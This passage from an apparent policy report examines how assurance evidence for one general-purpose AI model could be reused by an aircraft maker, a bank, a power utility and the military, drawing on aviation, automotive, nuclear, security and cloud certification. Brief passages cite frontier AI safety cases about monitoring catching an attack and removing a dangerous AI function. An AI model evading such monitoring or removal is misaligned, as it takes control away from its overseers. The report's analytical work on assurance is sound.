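Failures that nobody noticed are also missing from the record. Suppose the bank reports 30 misread figures in a year, and its trial with planted errors showed that loan officers catch 60 percent of such errors. The true number is probably closer to 50. A vendor that passes on the count without the catch rate makes the model look more reliable than it is, especially when the count comes from customers who check its output carelessly.

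Fault reports are useful even without reliable counts, because engineers can turn them into tests. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that works on long tasks, and found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behavior in production. A vendor could do the same across sectors. If a bank reports that the model lost track of a loan guarantee on page 40 of a file, the vendor can write a test for another sector in which the critical alarm is 400th in a list.

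## How have regulated industries reused approval of a shared component?

Long before AI, other industries had to work out how to reuse assurance evidence for shared products such as operating systems, microchips and cloud services. In each of the six arrangements below, someone does part of the assurance work once or builds on work done for other customers. The arrangements differ in how much of that work they leave to the user.

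| Arrangement | What the supplier proves | Assumptions it states | What the user must still prove | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable aircraft software (AC 20-148) | The software meets some of the DO-178 objectives | Conditions for each objective, such as the same compiler | The conditions hold, and the software works in the new system | The FAA, as part of an aircraft or equipment approval |
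| Car parts (ISO 26262) | The part meets safety requirements that the supplier has assumed | The kind of vehicle the supplier had in mind | The real vehicle matches | The carmaker |
| Industrial safety devices (IEC 61508) | The device's failure rates and the quality of its development | Limits on use, listed in a safety manual | The whole safety function is reliable enough | The plant operator, often with an independent certifier |
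| Commercial parts in US nuclear plants | Often only that the part meets its catalog description | The published ratings | The part has the properties that its safety function needs | The plant or a company it hires, subject to federal inspection |
| Security products (Common Criteria) | Selected features meet standard security requirements | The configuration that the laboratory tested | The user relies only on those features, in that configuration | A national body, whose certificates other countries recognize |
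| Cloud services (FedRAMP) | The service meets standard security controls | Which services the approval covers, and which controls the customer must run | The agency's own setup is secure | Each agency, starting from the existing approval |

### One operating system in several aircraft

An operating system performs no aircraft function by itself, so the FAA has no ordinary way to approve one separately. Avionics makers used to settle each case of reuse with whichever FAA office handled the project, according to Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), gave suppliers a way to carry accepted evidence from one company's project to another's. The circular is voluntary and still active, though it refers to DO-178B rather than its successor, DO-178C.

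Suppose a supplier wants to sell an operating system to two avionics makers. For each DO-178 objective, the supplier states whether it claims full, partial or no credit, under what assumptions, and what the buyer must still do. It might claim full credit for an objective provided that nobody changes the source code or the compiler. A buyer that switches compilers loses that credit. Each buyer also has to test timing and memory use on its own hardware, which the supplier has never seen.

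The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved the first aircraft or piece of equipment that contains the software. A second avionics maker can then use the same version, within the limits in the letter, without another FAA review of the supplier's data, unless the new installation raises a safety concern. The letter states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. *Jeppesen earns FAA acceptance for electronic charts integration toolkit* (Wood, 2009) reports that the chart company Jeppesen received such a letter in 2009 for software that connects its electronic charts to onboard navigation systems.

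Under the circular, a supplier can also protect its source code by placing it in escrow instead of handing it to buyers, as long as the FAA can inspect it. The supplier must keep a list of everyone who uses the component and set up a way to share reports of problems in service.

### Parts for cars, factories and nuclear plants

A chip maker often designs a microcontroller before it knows which cars will contain it. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier designs the chip around plausible assumptions about its use, such as that it will control power steering and that a separate circuit will cut the motor within 10 milliseconds of a fault signal. If a carmaker's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the carmaker has to change the circuit, get the chip changed or show that the slower response is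 safe. No US agency approves the result, because carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety rules.

IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment more generally. The maker of a pressure sensor supplies a safety manual that lists how the sensor can fail, how often, and what tests it needs in service. A chemical plant that uses the sensor in an emergency shutdown must calculate the reliability of the whole shutdown. If the sensor fails once in 2,000 demands, the controller once in 10,000 and the valve once in 250, the shutdown will fail about once in 220, mostly because of the valve, and even a much better sensor would barely change that.

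Nuclear plants use a process called commercial-grade dedication to accept parts that were not designed for nuclear use. The plant, or a company it hires, identifies the part's critical characteristics, such as how fast a relay switches and whether it still works during an earthquake. It then verifies them by testing the part, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the manufacture or studying the part's past performance. Whoever dedicates the part also becomes responsible for evaluating defects and reporting serious ones to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

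Dedication requires little from the supplier, much like the bank's tests of a model on its own loan files in the four-customer example. But tests alone are weak evidence for software, and a plant usually needs to know how the supplier developed it. In 2022 the NRC endorsed an industry method that lets plants use an IEC 61508 certificate as part of the evidence about how a digital device was developed. The nuclear sector can therefore accept evidence produced for other sectors, but the certificate covers only how well the supplier developed the device, and the plant still has to show that the device suits its job.

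### A certificate for the wrong feature

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), 35 nations belonged to its mutual recognition arrangement as of July 2025. In the United States, a vendor hires one of nine approved commercial laboratories. The vendor and laboratory choose which features to test and which "protection profile" to test them against. A protection profile is a baseline set of security requirements for one type of product. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs, checks the laboratory's report and adds the product to a public list. Federal agencies must choose from this list when buying commercial IT products for national security systems.

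The inspector general examined how Ivanti Connect Secure got onto the list. Ivanti markets the product as a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect securely to a network from outside. But the company had it tested as a general network device, so nobody evaluated the VPN for the certificate. More than 97 percent of the VPNs on the list had gone through tests designed for VPNs. Buyers had to read long evaluation documents to discover the omission.

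The evidence was also out of date. The laboratory searched for known vulnerabilities in October 2023. Ivanti disclosed two serious new ones on January 10, 2024, and attackers were soon exploiting them. The laboratory did some retesting on February 6, but Ivanti disclosed another vulnerability two days later. NIAP certified the product on February 23 without knowing about this last vulnerability.

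NIAP has since required vendors to have a product's core feature tested. It also agreed to search for new vulnerabilities just before certification and to list the features that laboratories have not tested. An AI vendor's certificates need the same kind of list, because a utility could easily assume that a certificate for a hosted service's access controls meant someone had checked the alarm summaries.

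### FedRAMP and the military

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies the same idea to cloud services. A provider implements a standard set of security controls, an independent assessor checks them, and agencies can reuse the resulting file. Under a 2022 law, agencies should favor accepting an existing approval but may still ask for more, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

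The military accepts a suitable FedRAMP approval for its least sensitive data and adds requirements at higher impact levels, so a vendor with FedRAMP approval has a head start. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini for Government, the first product on GenAI.mil, has approval at Impact Level 5.

FedRAMP has been slow. It acknowledged that only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, with final approvals taking more than a year and sometimes almost two (FedRAMP, 2025). Its replacement process, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated checks. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had received a Moderate authorization under 20x, then still a pilot. FedRAMP now calls its approvals "certifications" and in November announced the first full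 20x certification at Class C, the second highest of its four classes (FedRAMP, 2026).

FedRAMP's reasons for putting ChatGPT Enterprise on its priority list included its business features, its separation of customers' data and demand from agencies, but not the accuracy of its answers.

### How much work has reuse saved?

A bill in the U.S. Congress states that 239 cloud providers had FedRAMP approvals by the end of fiscal 2021, and that agencies had reused these more than 2,700 times, or about 11 times each. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that sponsoring one approval mostly costs an agency between $69,000 and $400,000. If every reuse had avoided that cost, agencies would have saved between $186 million and $1.1 billion, but no public audit gives a reliable total for the savings.

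That range is better read as an upper limit, because agencies still spend time reviewing a file they reuse, and some would never have bought the service if they had had to pay for a full approval. When only 38 providers complied with FedRAMP, ExecutiveGov reported an estimate of $70 million a year in avoided costs. But GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found the program's actual costs unclear, so nobody can calculate the net savings with confidence. Agencies and providers also told GAO that they still faced duplicate security reviews, according to Nextgov's *GSA, OMB lag on FedRAMP improvements, GAO finds* (2024). FedRAMP stopped publishing its reuse counts in July 2026, so outsiders now have less data to work with.

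The program has also caused problems. In GAO's 2026 report, officials at 15 of 24 agencies described trouble finding approved vendors. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to restart a purchase after its vendor gave up an approval that had become too expensive to maintain. Officials at the Small Business Administration found it hard to tell which of a large provider's services the approval covered. Buyers of Ivanti's VPN had much the same problem.

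The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021) looked more directly at whether officials reuse each other's work. It examined four organizations that had orders to share and reuse security assessments, and two did so. The Defense Logistics Agency did not share its files because its officials wrongly believed that its unique missions exempted it. The public summary gives no figure for savings. In the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), the deputy secretary was still pressing senior leaders to adopt a culture of reciprocity.

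A system for sharing evidence can fail even when people use it, if they don't read the evidence. MeriTalk reports that another audit found officials in the armed services had relied on three approved commercial cloud services without reviewing all the required documents, and so may not have known about the risks.

### Why the United States and Europe accept each other's aircraft approvals

The US–EU aviation safety agreement, in force since 2011, lets the FAA and EASA rely on much of each other's certification work. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the agencies can do this for software because both accept DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee. An avionics maker can therefore prepare one set of software records for both agencies.

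Machine learning has no such shared standard yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may have to certify the same product twice until one exists, and suggest that the two authorities agree on project-specific conditions in the meantime. Even a common standard doesn't always prevent a second review. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, EASA carried out its own review before it let the aircraft return to service in Europe.

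The FAA and EASA also share the job of keeping aircraft safe. Bank supervisors and grid regulators have no comparable agreement with either agency, and no common standard on which to base one.

### Ariane 5: sound software on the wrong rocket

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. The same software had worked well on Ariane 4.

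Part of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so the launch crew could restart the countdown quickly if they halted it at the last moment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

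While it ran, the function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The programmers had identified seven variables that might overflow during conversion. They protected four of them and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer and partly because they reasoned that those three could not get too large. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

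About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number overflowed and the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran identical software and did the same about a twentieth of a second later. It sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer then swiveled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The supplier had not broken its specification. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification, so nobody tested the unit against that path. The unit's documents also omitted its limit on horizontal velocity. Engineers used a simulated unit in the full-system tests, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. The board concluded that a ground test with the predicted flight data would have exposed the fault. It wanted every mission-critical device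 to come with a declaration of its limits.

If the supplier of the software reused from Ariane 4 had written "valid only while this value stays below 32,768", an engineer with Ariane 5's flight data could have found the problem before launch. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, since none of them could have reached the limit. AC 20-148 requires a very similar statement for reusable software components.

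### Could a general-purpose model meet the same conditions?

In the arrangements that work well, the user knows which version the evidence covers, the component has a narrow, documented interface, the supplier writes down its assumptions, and users hear about defects. A frequently updated general-purpose model does badly on the first of these, though the vendor could change that. The FAA issues an AC 20-148 letter only after approving a product that contains the component, and the letter does not cover modified versions. Collins and the FAA needed more than a year just to agree on a method for one small network. A vendor with monthly releases would be at least a dozen versions ahead by the time a letter arrived. It would have to maintain a frozen version for years, along with the filters and standing instructions around it.

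FedRAMP tolerates change better because it keeps checking a service after approval. One aim of 20x, according to GAO, is to make at least 80 percent of its requirements automatically checkable. Automated checks suit questions whose right answer stays the same after every update, such as whether the service encrypts stored data. A vendor could also rerun a fixed set of behavioral tests on each new model, but the utility would learn little from a pass about how the model handles alarms unlike those in the set.

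The interface is a harder problem. An operating system offers a list of functions, each with a permitted range of inputs, whereas a language model can accept and return any text. The utility could narrow this by giving the summarizer numbered alarms in a fixed format and allowing it to return only a list of those numbers. Ordinary software could then reject any number that was not in the input, though it could not check whether the model had picked the right alarms. The bank is paying for written assessments, so it can't restrict its tool this far.

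The vendor can list some assumptions, such as the languages it tested, the maximum document length and the random sampling settings. Software can enforce several of them, for instance by refusing a file of more than 200 pages. But nobody can search a model's billions of weights for the conditions under which it will fail, the way Ariane's programmers could search their code and find all seven risky conversions. The vendor will discover many of these conditions only when a customer runs into them, as with the unit labels that disappeared from long tables. Deployers should therefore treat any condition missing from the vendor's list as untested.

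Notice of defects is the easiest condition to meet, since a vendor can keep a register of which deployer runs which version. The vendor first has to define a defect, however. An operating system that returns a wrong result for a valid request is clearly defective, but a model that omits an alarm once in 10,000 summaries may be performing as promised. A contract could require notice of any reproducible failure and of any error rate above the promised one. The notice should go straight to each deployer, because a public list can be out of date. The inspector general told NIAP about the Ivanti vulnerabilities in May 2024, and the product was still on the public list 14 months later.

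## Could one assurance case serve all four sectors?

In a modular assurance case, the vendor's core case covers facts about the model that hold wherever it runs, such as which weights the vendor shipped and what data it trained them on. Each deployer's sector case covers what happens when the model is wrong, which only the deployer knows, and cites the core case where it helps. A chip maker does something similar when it gives a carmaker a list of assumptions, but a language model has far more ways to fail than a chip.

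### How one case relies on another

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. Other symbols record context and assumptions. Version 3 of SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) develops the notation for cases split into modules.

According to fortiss' *ExplicitCase Assurance Case Editor*, a module holds the goals, evidence and context for one aspect of a case. An "away goal" refers to a goal in another module and can be broken down or supported only there. The utility could therefore cite the vendor's claim about the weights without holding the training records behind it. The toolmaker Adelard also lists "away assumptions", which repeat an assumption from another module, and contracts, which are modules that connect a goal needing support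 to one that supplies it.

The assumptions matter most in a core claim, which has the form "if these conditions hold, the model does this". The vendor has to prove that conditional statement, and the deployer has to prove that the conditions hold in its own use. If a condition fails, the model may still behave as described, but nobody has shown that it will. Designers of complex systems use the same idea to divide up engineering work, and *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) applies it to assurance.

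### A core case and four sector cases

For the model in the four-customer example, the vendor might offer five core claims.

| Core claim | Vendor's evidence | What each deployer must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Version identity: this copy has the weights that the vendor tested | Digitally signed files | It checked the signature and has not compressed or retrained the model |
| Data lineage: the vendor can trace the weights to recorded data and training runs | Training records and an outside reviewer's report | The sources and end date of the data suit its use |
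| Security: outsiders cannot alter the weights or read customers' inputs | An independent audit | It runs the audited service in the audited configuration |
| Measured limits: the model gets the unit wrong for fewer than one in 1,000 figures in short tables | 3,000 independent tests without an error | Its tables have at most 40 rows, print a unit beside each figure and resemble the test tables |
| Defect notice: the vendor reports any reproducible fault to every deployer within a day | A register of deployers and records of drills | A named person receives the notice and can act on it |

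The core claims state facts about the model without using the word "safe", and they leave safety to the sector cases. This makes them more modest than either type of claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which separates direct assertions of safety from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints.

| Use | A hazard to control | Who sets the tolerable failure rate | Human role | Environment |
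|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser | A climb too early for the aircraft's weight | The aircraft maker, in agreement with the FAA | The pilot decides whether to request the change | An onboard computer with fixed data feeds |
| Alarm summarizer | The summary omits an overloaded line | The utility | The operator acts, with or without checking the full list | Hundreds of alarms within minutes, often out of order |
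| Credit drafts | The same misread figure in thousands of loans | The bank | The loan officer reads and signs | Documents from applicants, some of them dishonest |
| Fuel planner | A unit receives a quarter of the fuel it needs | The military program | The supply officer approves the plan | Missing reports and false data from an enemy |

The vendor could not fill in this second table, even with unlimited testing, because most of the entries depend on the deployers' decisions.

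### One core claim in four places

The claim about units is useful to follow because all four uses involve numbers with units and the vendor has good evidence for the claim.

The vendor's claim works best at the bank. Business accounts usually come in short tables, and the bank's software can write the unit beside each figure before the model reads it. If the tables resemble the vendor's tests, the bank can use the claim as it stands, but it still has to work out the consequences. With 20 important figures in a draft, an error rate of one in 1,000 would put a wrong unit in about 2 percent of drafts, or 60 of the 3,000 applications that arrive each month. If loan officers catch 60 percent of the errors, 24 faulty drafts a month could get through. The bank might decide that this is too many and add a conventional check against last year's accounts.

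On the aircraft, the conditions about tables are even easier to meet, because conventional software builds a table of a dozen rows in the same format every time. But the version identity condition fails if the full model does not fit on the onboard computer and the aircraft maker compresses it, because the 3,000 tests were run on a different copy. If the vendor supplies the test tables, the aircraft maker can rerun them on the flight hardware and re-establish the claim with little effort. The aircraft maker would still want a rule-based check that rejects any level above the maximum for the aircraft's weight.

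The claim is much less useful to the utility. A disturbance can produce a list of 400 alarms, ten times the permitted length. The utility could split the list into ten parts, but this might separate two alarms that make sense only together. The guaranteed error rate is also too high for so many readings. If each alarm carries one reading, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean that about a third of disturbances had at least one reading with the wrong unit. The utility's main worry is a missing alarm, which the claim doesn't cover.

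For the fuel planner, the enemy chooses some of the inputs. The vendor's figure of one in 1,000 describes a particular mix of ordinary tables. An enemy who discovers a layout that always confuses the model will send that layout every time, and passing any number of tests on ordinary tables can't rule out such a layout. The army's best option is to stop relying on the claim. Conventional software can convert every quantity to liters before it reaches the model and reject any other unit in the plan. The sector case then needs evidence about a short conversion program, which is much easier to provide.

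Defect notices transfer between sectors far better, because a warning that the model loses unit labels means the same thing in all four. Only who receives the warning and what they do about it will differ.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose the utility cites four core claims and assigns each a doubt, meaning the chance that the claim is false: 2 percent for version identity, 3 percent for security, 4 percent for measured limits and 1 percent for defect notice. Doubt is separate from the model's error rate. The 4 percent is the chance that the true error rate exceeds one in 1,000.

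If the conclusion follows logically from the four premises, it can be false only when at least one of them is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

doubt in the conclusion ≤ 2% + 3% + 4% + 1% = 10%

The chance that at least one premise is false reaches 10 percent only if no two premises are ever false together. It is 9.7 percent if the doubts are independent, and may be as low as 4 percent if they all have the same cause. The utility then has to add its own premises. If it sees a 5 percent chance that its list of hazards is incomplete and a 10 percent chance that operators won't check the full alarm list, the upper bound rises to 25 percent. Even with a perfect core case, the upper bound would still be 15 percent.

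Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a strict method for writing and checking assurance cases, and once used this sum throughout. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they still find it useful in some cases but no longer recommend it for general use, because it largely ignores how the premises relate to each other and makes every large case seem too doubtful to accept. With twenty premises, each doubted by 5 percent, the ceiling on doubt in the conclusion would be 100 percent.

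*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a plan to take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. It assigns 48 percent confidence that monitoring detects an attack in time, 81 percent that staff then update the safety case, and 56 percent that they then remove the system. Each figure assumes that the previous step succeeded, so multiplying them gives the correct confidence in the whole plan, about 22 percent. Adding the doubts about each step instead gives 115 percent, which would support no confidence at all.

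When two kinds of evidence support the same claim, their doubts multiply instead. If the vendor's tests leave 4 percent doubt and the utility's own tests leave 10 percent, 0.4 percent remains. This works only if the two sets of tests would fail for different reasons. If the same AI judge graded both, a single flaw in the judge could make both sets of results unreliable.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle this by multiplying the combined confidence by their confidence that the evidence is independent. In their example, testing alone gives 95 percent confidence and a second analysis gives 90 percent. Together they give 99.5 percent, but with 90 percent confidence in independence the figure drops to 89.5 percent, which is lower than for testing alone. More supporting evidence can't make a claim less likely, so the lower figure is best treated as a reason to examine the independence more closely.

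Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. In one example, averaging the confidence in two claims, one held at 95 percent and the other at 50, gave 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten pieces, each also held at 95 percent, raised the average to 90.9 percent without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that splitting a claim should change the confidence in its parts, and that assessors must reject an unsound argument before they calculate anything. Surveys still find few practitioners enthusiastic about such numbers.

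*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a finer measure that divides an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This would help a deployer distinguish a core claim that has failed some tests from one that nobody has tested. In the paper's worked example, lowering confidence in one assumption also lowered confidence in the top claim.

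*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also sorts doubts by their source. The vendor can reduce doubt about its evidence by running more tests. Contextual doubt comes from conditions outside the vendor's control, so the deployer has to reduce it, for instance by monitoring the model in operation.

### Methods that could supply the parts

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of York, is the closest match to this structure. It arranges a case in layers. The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The next is a system argument covering hazards, operators and the operating environment, which is supported by one or more model arguments. The paper provides separate modules for single-purpose and general-purpose models, and the single-purpose module can rest on the general-purpose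 one. In the four-customer example, the general-purpose module would be the start of a core case, and the layers above it would go into the sector cases.

The general-purpose module is still a template, and its top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. That claim suits questions such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The module would need quite different subclaims to cover a bank's question about how often the model misreads a balance sheet.

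For single-purpose models, Habli and colleagues use an older York method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developer collects an argument and evidence to support the final claim that the model meets its assigned safety requirements in a defined environment.

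A hospital example shows how developers can train a model to reduce a known hazard. A model that recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis would have made a sudden, large dose change in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians treating the same patients. Such changes can dangerously raise or lower blood pressure. The developers added a penalty for them and retrained the model, which reduced the figure to 8 percent. A general AI vendor can't easily do this for four customers, because it trained the model before it knew their hazards, and retraining it for one customer could change it for the others. AMLAS is therefore better suited to a version that a deployer trains further for its own use.

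Assurance 2.0 provides rules for joining the parts. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how each step of the argument can have a "side-claim" that states what makes the step valid, for example that a list of hazards is complete. Assessors can check a subcase separately and then use only its top claim, as mathematicians use a lemma. They can also reuse standard pieces of argument, ideally certified in advance. These methods would suit a core case well.

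The obstacle is that Assurance 2.0 requires a level of understanding that nobody has for a large language model. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and they say justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. The lack of understanding also limits one of the method's main benefits. If assessors are 95 percent confident that software has no critical faults, then after a run of failure-free hours they can expect about ten times as many further hours without failure. Testing alone would give them only even odds of the same number again. Nobody could reasonably start with 95 percent confidence that a language model has no serious faults.

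AI companies have begun to write safety cases, mostly about catastrophic harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments a developer might use and rates them on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Habli and colleagues report that Anthropic has published preliminary cases and uses safety cases to support its policy on scaling up its models.

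Some assurance cases argue that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a novel cyberattack, but the four deployers need proof that it can do a job reliably. A model that lacks the skill to attack a power grid may also be unable to summarize the grid's alarms. The two kinds of case could share claims about security and which model version they cover, but little of the test evidence.

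### A trial run at aviation's highest level

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* examines how a safety argument might work for a neural network whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE companies published the study in July 2026, and the FAA paid for it. The study is not FAA policy, and its system is hypothetical.

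They used the Overarching Properties, three criteria that the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to show that unconventional software complies with the rules. "Intent" means the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the system. "Correctness" means the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. "Innocuity" means anything in the product beyond the requirements causes no unacceptable harm. Earlier work had tried the approach on a level D network.

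The new system steers an aircraft toward the center of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three separate networks. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system compares the three answers and sends corrections to the autopilot. The researchers chose this system from four candidates because its model was complex, it was already implemented and they could publish work on it. They assumed it was level A to make it a severe test of the arguments.

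The network and its data came from public research. The images came from a flight simulator and showed one runway from a camera on the right wing of a small Cessna. The original developers shrank each image to 8 by 16 gray pixels, then trained the network on 179,327 images covering morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions and tested it on another 26,396. Its combined error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night.

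Paul and colleagues then derived requirements from the hazards. Wrong steering and loss of steering would both be catastrophic, and two failures inside the network could cause them. The network might misread a slightly distorted image, or the input filter might block images unlike the training data, leaving no output. To deal with distortion, Paul and colleagues required the training data to include every known natural variation that could affect the output.

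Innocuity was the hardest property to argue because engineers can't always trace parts of a neural network to requirements. The researchers therefore required developers to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable result and to control each one, either in the network's requirements or in the equipment that receives its output.

The most useful finding was that a network can give a wrong answer to a normal image it has not seen before, and nothing inside the network can detect the mistake. Some other part of the aircraft has to detect it. Paul and colleagues therefore required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Two networks that agree on the same wrong position would not trigger this safeguard, which the researchers present as a simple illustration.

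The study shows that engineers can write a clear argument about a level A network and connect the network's weaknesses to the aircraft's hazards, but it does not show that this network would pass. The researchers set out premises and leave the applicant to prove them. None of the requirements they list sets a limit on acceptable error in position or angle, so nobody could decide whether a night score of 15.7 is good enough. The researchers also concede that it is hard to prove that developers have found every possible failure.

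They leave several questions for later work:

- How can engineers define an abnormal input when the inputs are as complex as images?
- How can they put a failure probability on a network, as they do for an ordinary sensor?
- Could the arguments include some explanation of how the network works?
- How can they test efficiently whether a dataset represents real operations?
- How can a system detect the network's failures while it is running?

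A vendor selling to four sectors would face all of these, and the first is much worse for free text than for pictures of a runway. The arguments also cover only supervised learning so far. The study supports part of the modular approach, because the argument for the network relies on written assumptions about the equipment on either side of it, such as the assumption that images are processed in flight exactly as they were during development. But Paul and colleagues insist that engineers analyze all three properties in the same context. An aircraft maker would therefore have to make the two contexts match before combining a vendor's all-purpose Correctness argument with its own Intent argument.

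### Objections, and how well the replies work

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, not of a component. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, failed even though its software did what its specification required. On this view, a vendor's "safety case" for a model makes no sense.

The core case described above is fully compatible with this, because it includes no claims about safety. Habli and colleagues similarly recommend assessing the risk as soon as the context of use is known. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of development affect one another. If the work is divided, a vendor and a utility could each complete their part and still miss a fault that arises only when their parts are combined, as when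 the utility's prompt makes the model shorten long lists. The deployer has to test the assembled system, because no one else can.

A second criticism of the core case comes from the same paper, in which Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers often call a system safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence. The vendor's claim about measured limits has this weakness, and the claim about data lineage only partly makes up for it. The vendor can record its safety decisions for the next model, but it can't make them retroactively for one it has already trained.

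Written cases can also become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, which Habli and colleagues cite. People writing a case for a product tend to look for reasons to approve it, and a vendor with four customers waiting would have a strong motive to do so. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety".

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that every case include a documented search for "defeaters", or reasons why it might be wrong. Reviewers can go further and write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. For the claim about units, the vendor could pay a separate team a bounty for each table of 40 rows or fewer in which the model reports the wrong unit. If the team found that merged cells caused errors, the vendor would have to fix the model or add "no merged cells" to the assumptions. This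 is a good safeguard if the team is free to report errors that embarrass the vendor.

Critics, including Leveson, also point out that nobody has robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate. Habli and colleagues concede this and say that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. Nobody has a good reply yet, but an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant faults in a set of evidence, give half the reviewers the evidence alone and the other half the evidence with an argument, and count how many faults each group finds.

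The last objection is that the utility could write an excellent sector case and get no credit for it from auditors. Safety cases developed in Britain, where the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire. They suit regulators who set a goal and let companies decide how to reach it. NERC's present standards mostly list duties, and an auditor who asks for a list of people with access doesn't need an argument about alarm summaries.

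A power company might still write an assurance case for its own benefit, to decide whether to switch the summarizer on. NERC's draft cloud standards call for plans that would also leave more room for arguments and could cite the vendor's claims about version identity and security. The other three regimes already have some use for a written argument. An aircraft maker can present one to the FAA when negotiating a method for a new technology, a bank's validators can challenge one, and military testers can use one to decide what to test.

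### Three ways to share the work

| | One case for all four | Core case with sector cases | Evidence library without a shared argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor provides | A complete argument that the model is safe in every use | A few claims with their evidence and assumptions | Test results, faults and audit reports |
| What each deployer does | Accepts the case | Proves the assumptions and argues its own use | Builds its whole argument from the shared material |
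| What it needs | One version, one set of limits and an authority that all four sectors recognize | Stable versions, written assumptions and staff who can check them | A common format, clear definitions of failure and rules on access |
| Main weakness | The sectors' demands conflict | A deployer may cite a claim without checking its assumptions | A deployer may pick the results that suit it |

One assurance case could not serve all four sectors, even leaving aside the difficult technical questions. The aircraft maker and the military can't share one version, and no single authority could approve it for all four sectors. The case would also have to use the strictest failure limit throughout, so the bank would pay for proof that only the aircraft maker needed.

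The library is the easiest to start because nobody has to agree on what the evidence proves. It also addresses an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The vendor would publish its results by type of input, with the number of tests, the exact model version and the definition of an error. Deployers would add faults they had found, without the operational details. A utility could use the library even if its auditor had no interest in assurance arguments.

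But people can build a library of evidence without writing down the assumptions behind it. A library of records from successful Ariane 4 flights, for example, would not have revealed the limit on horizontal velocity. A mid-sized utility with no AI specialists would also struggle to turn thousands of test results into a decision. A core case does part of that work for the utility, but it requires checking five sets of assumptions for every new version.

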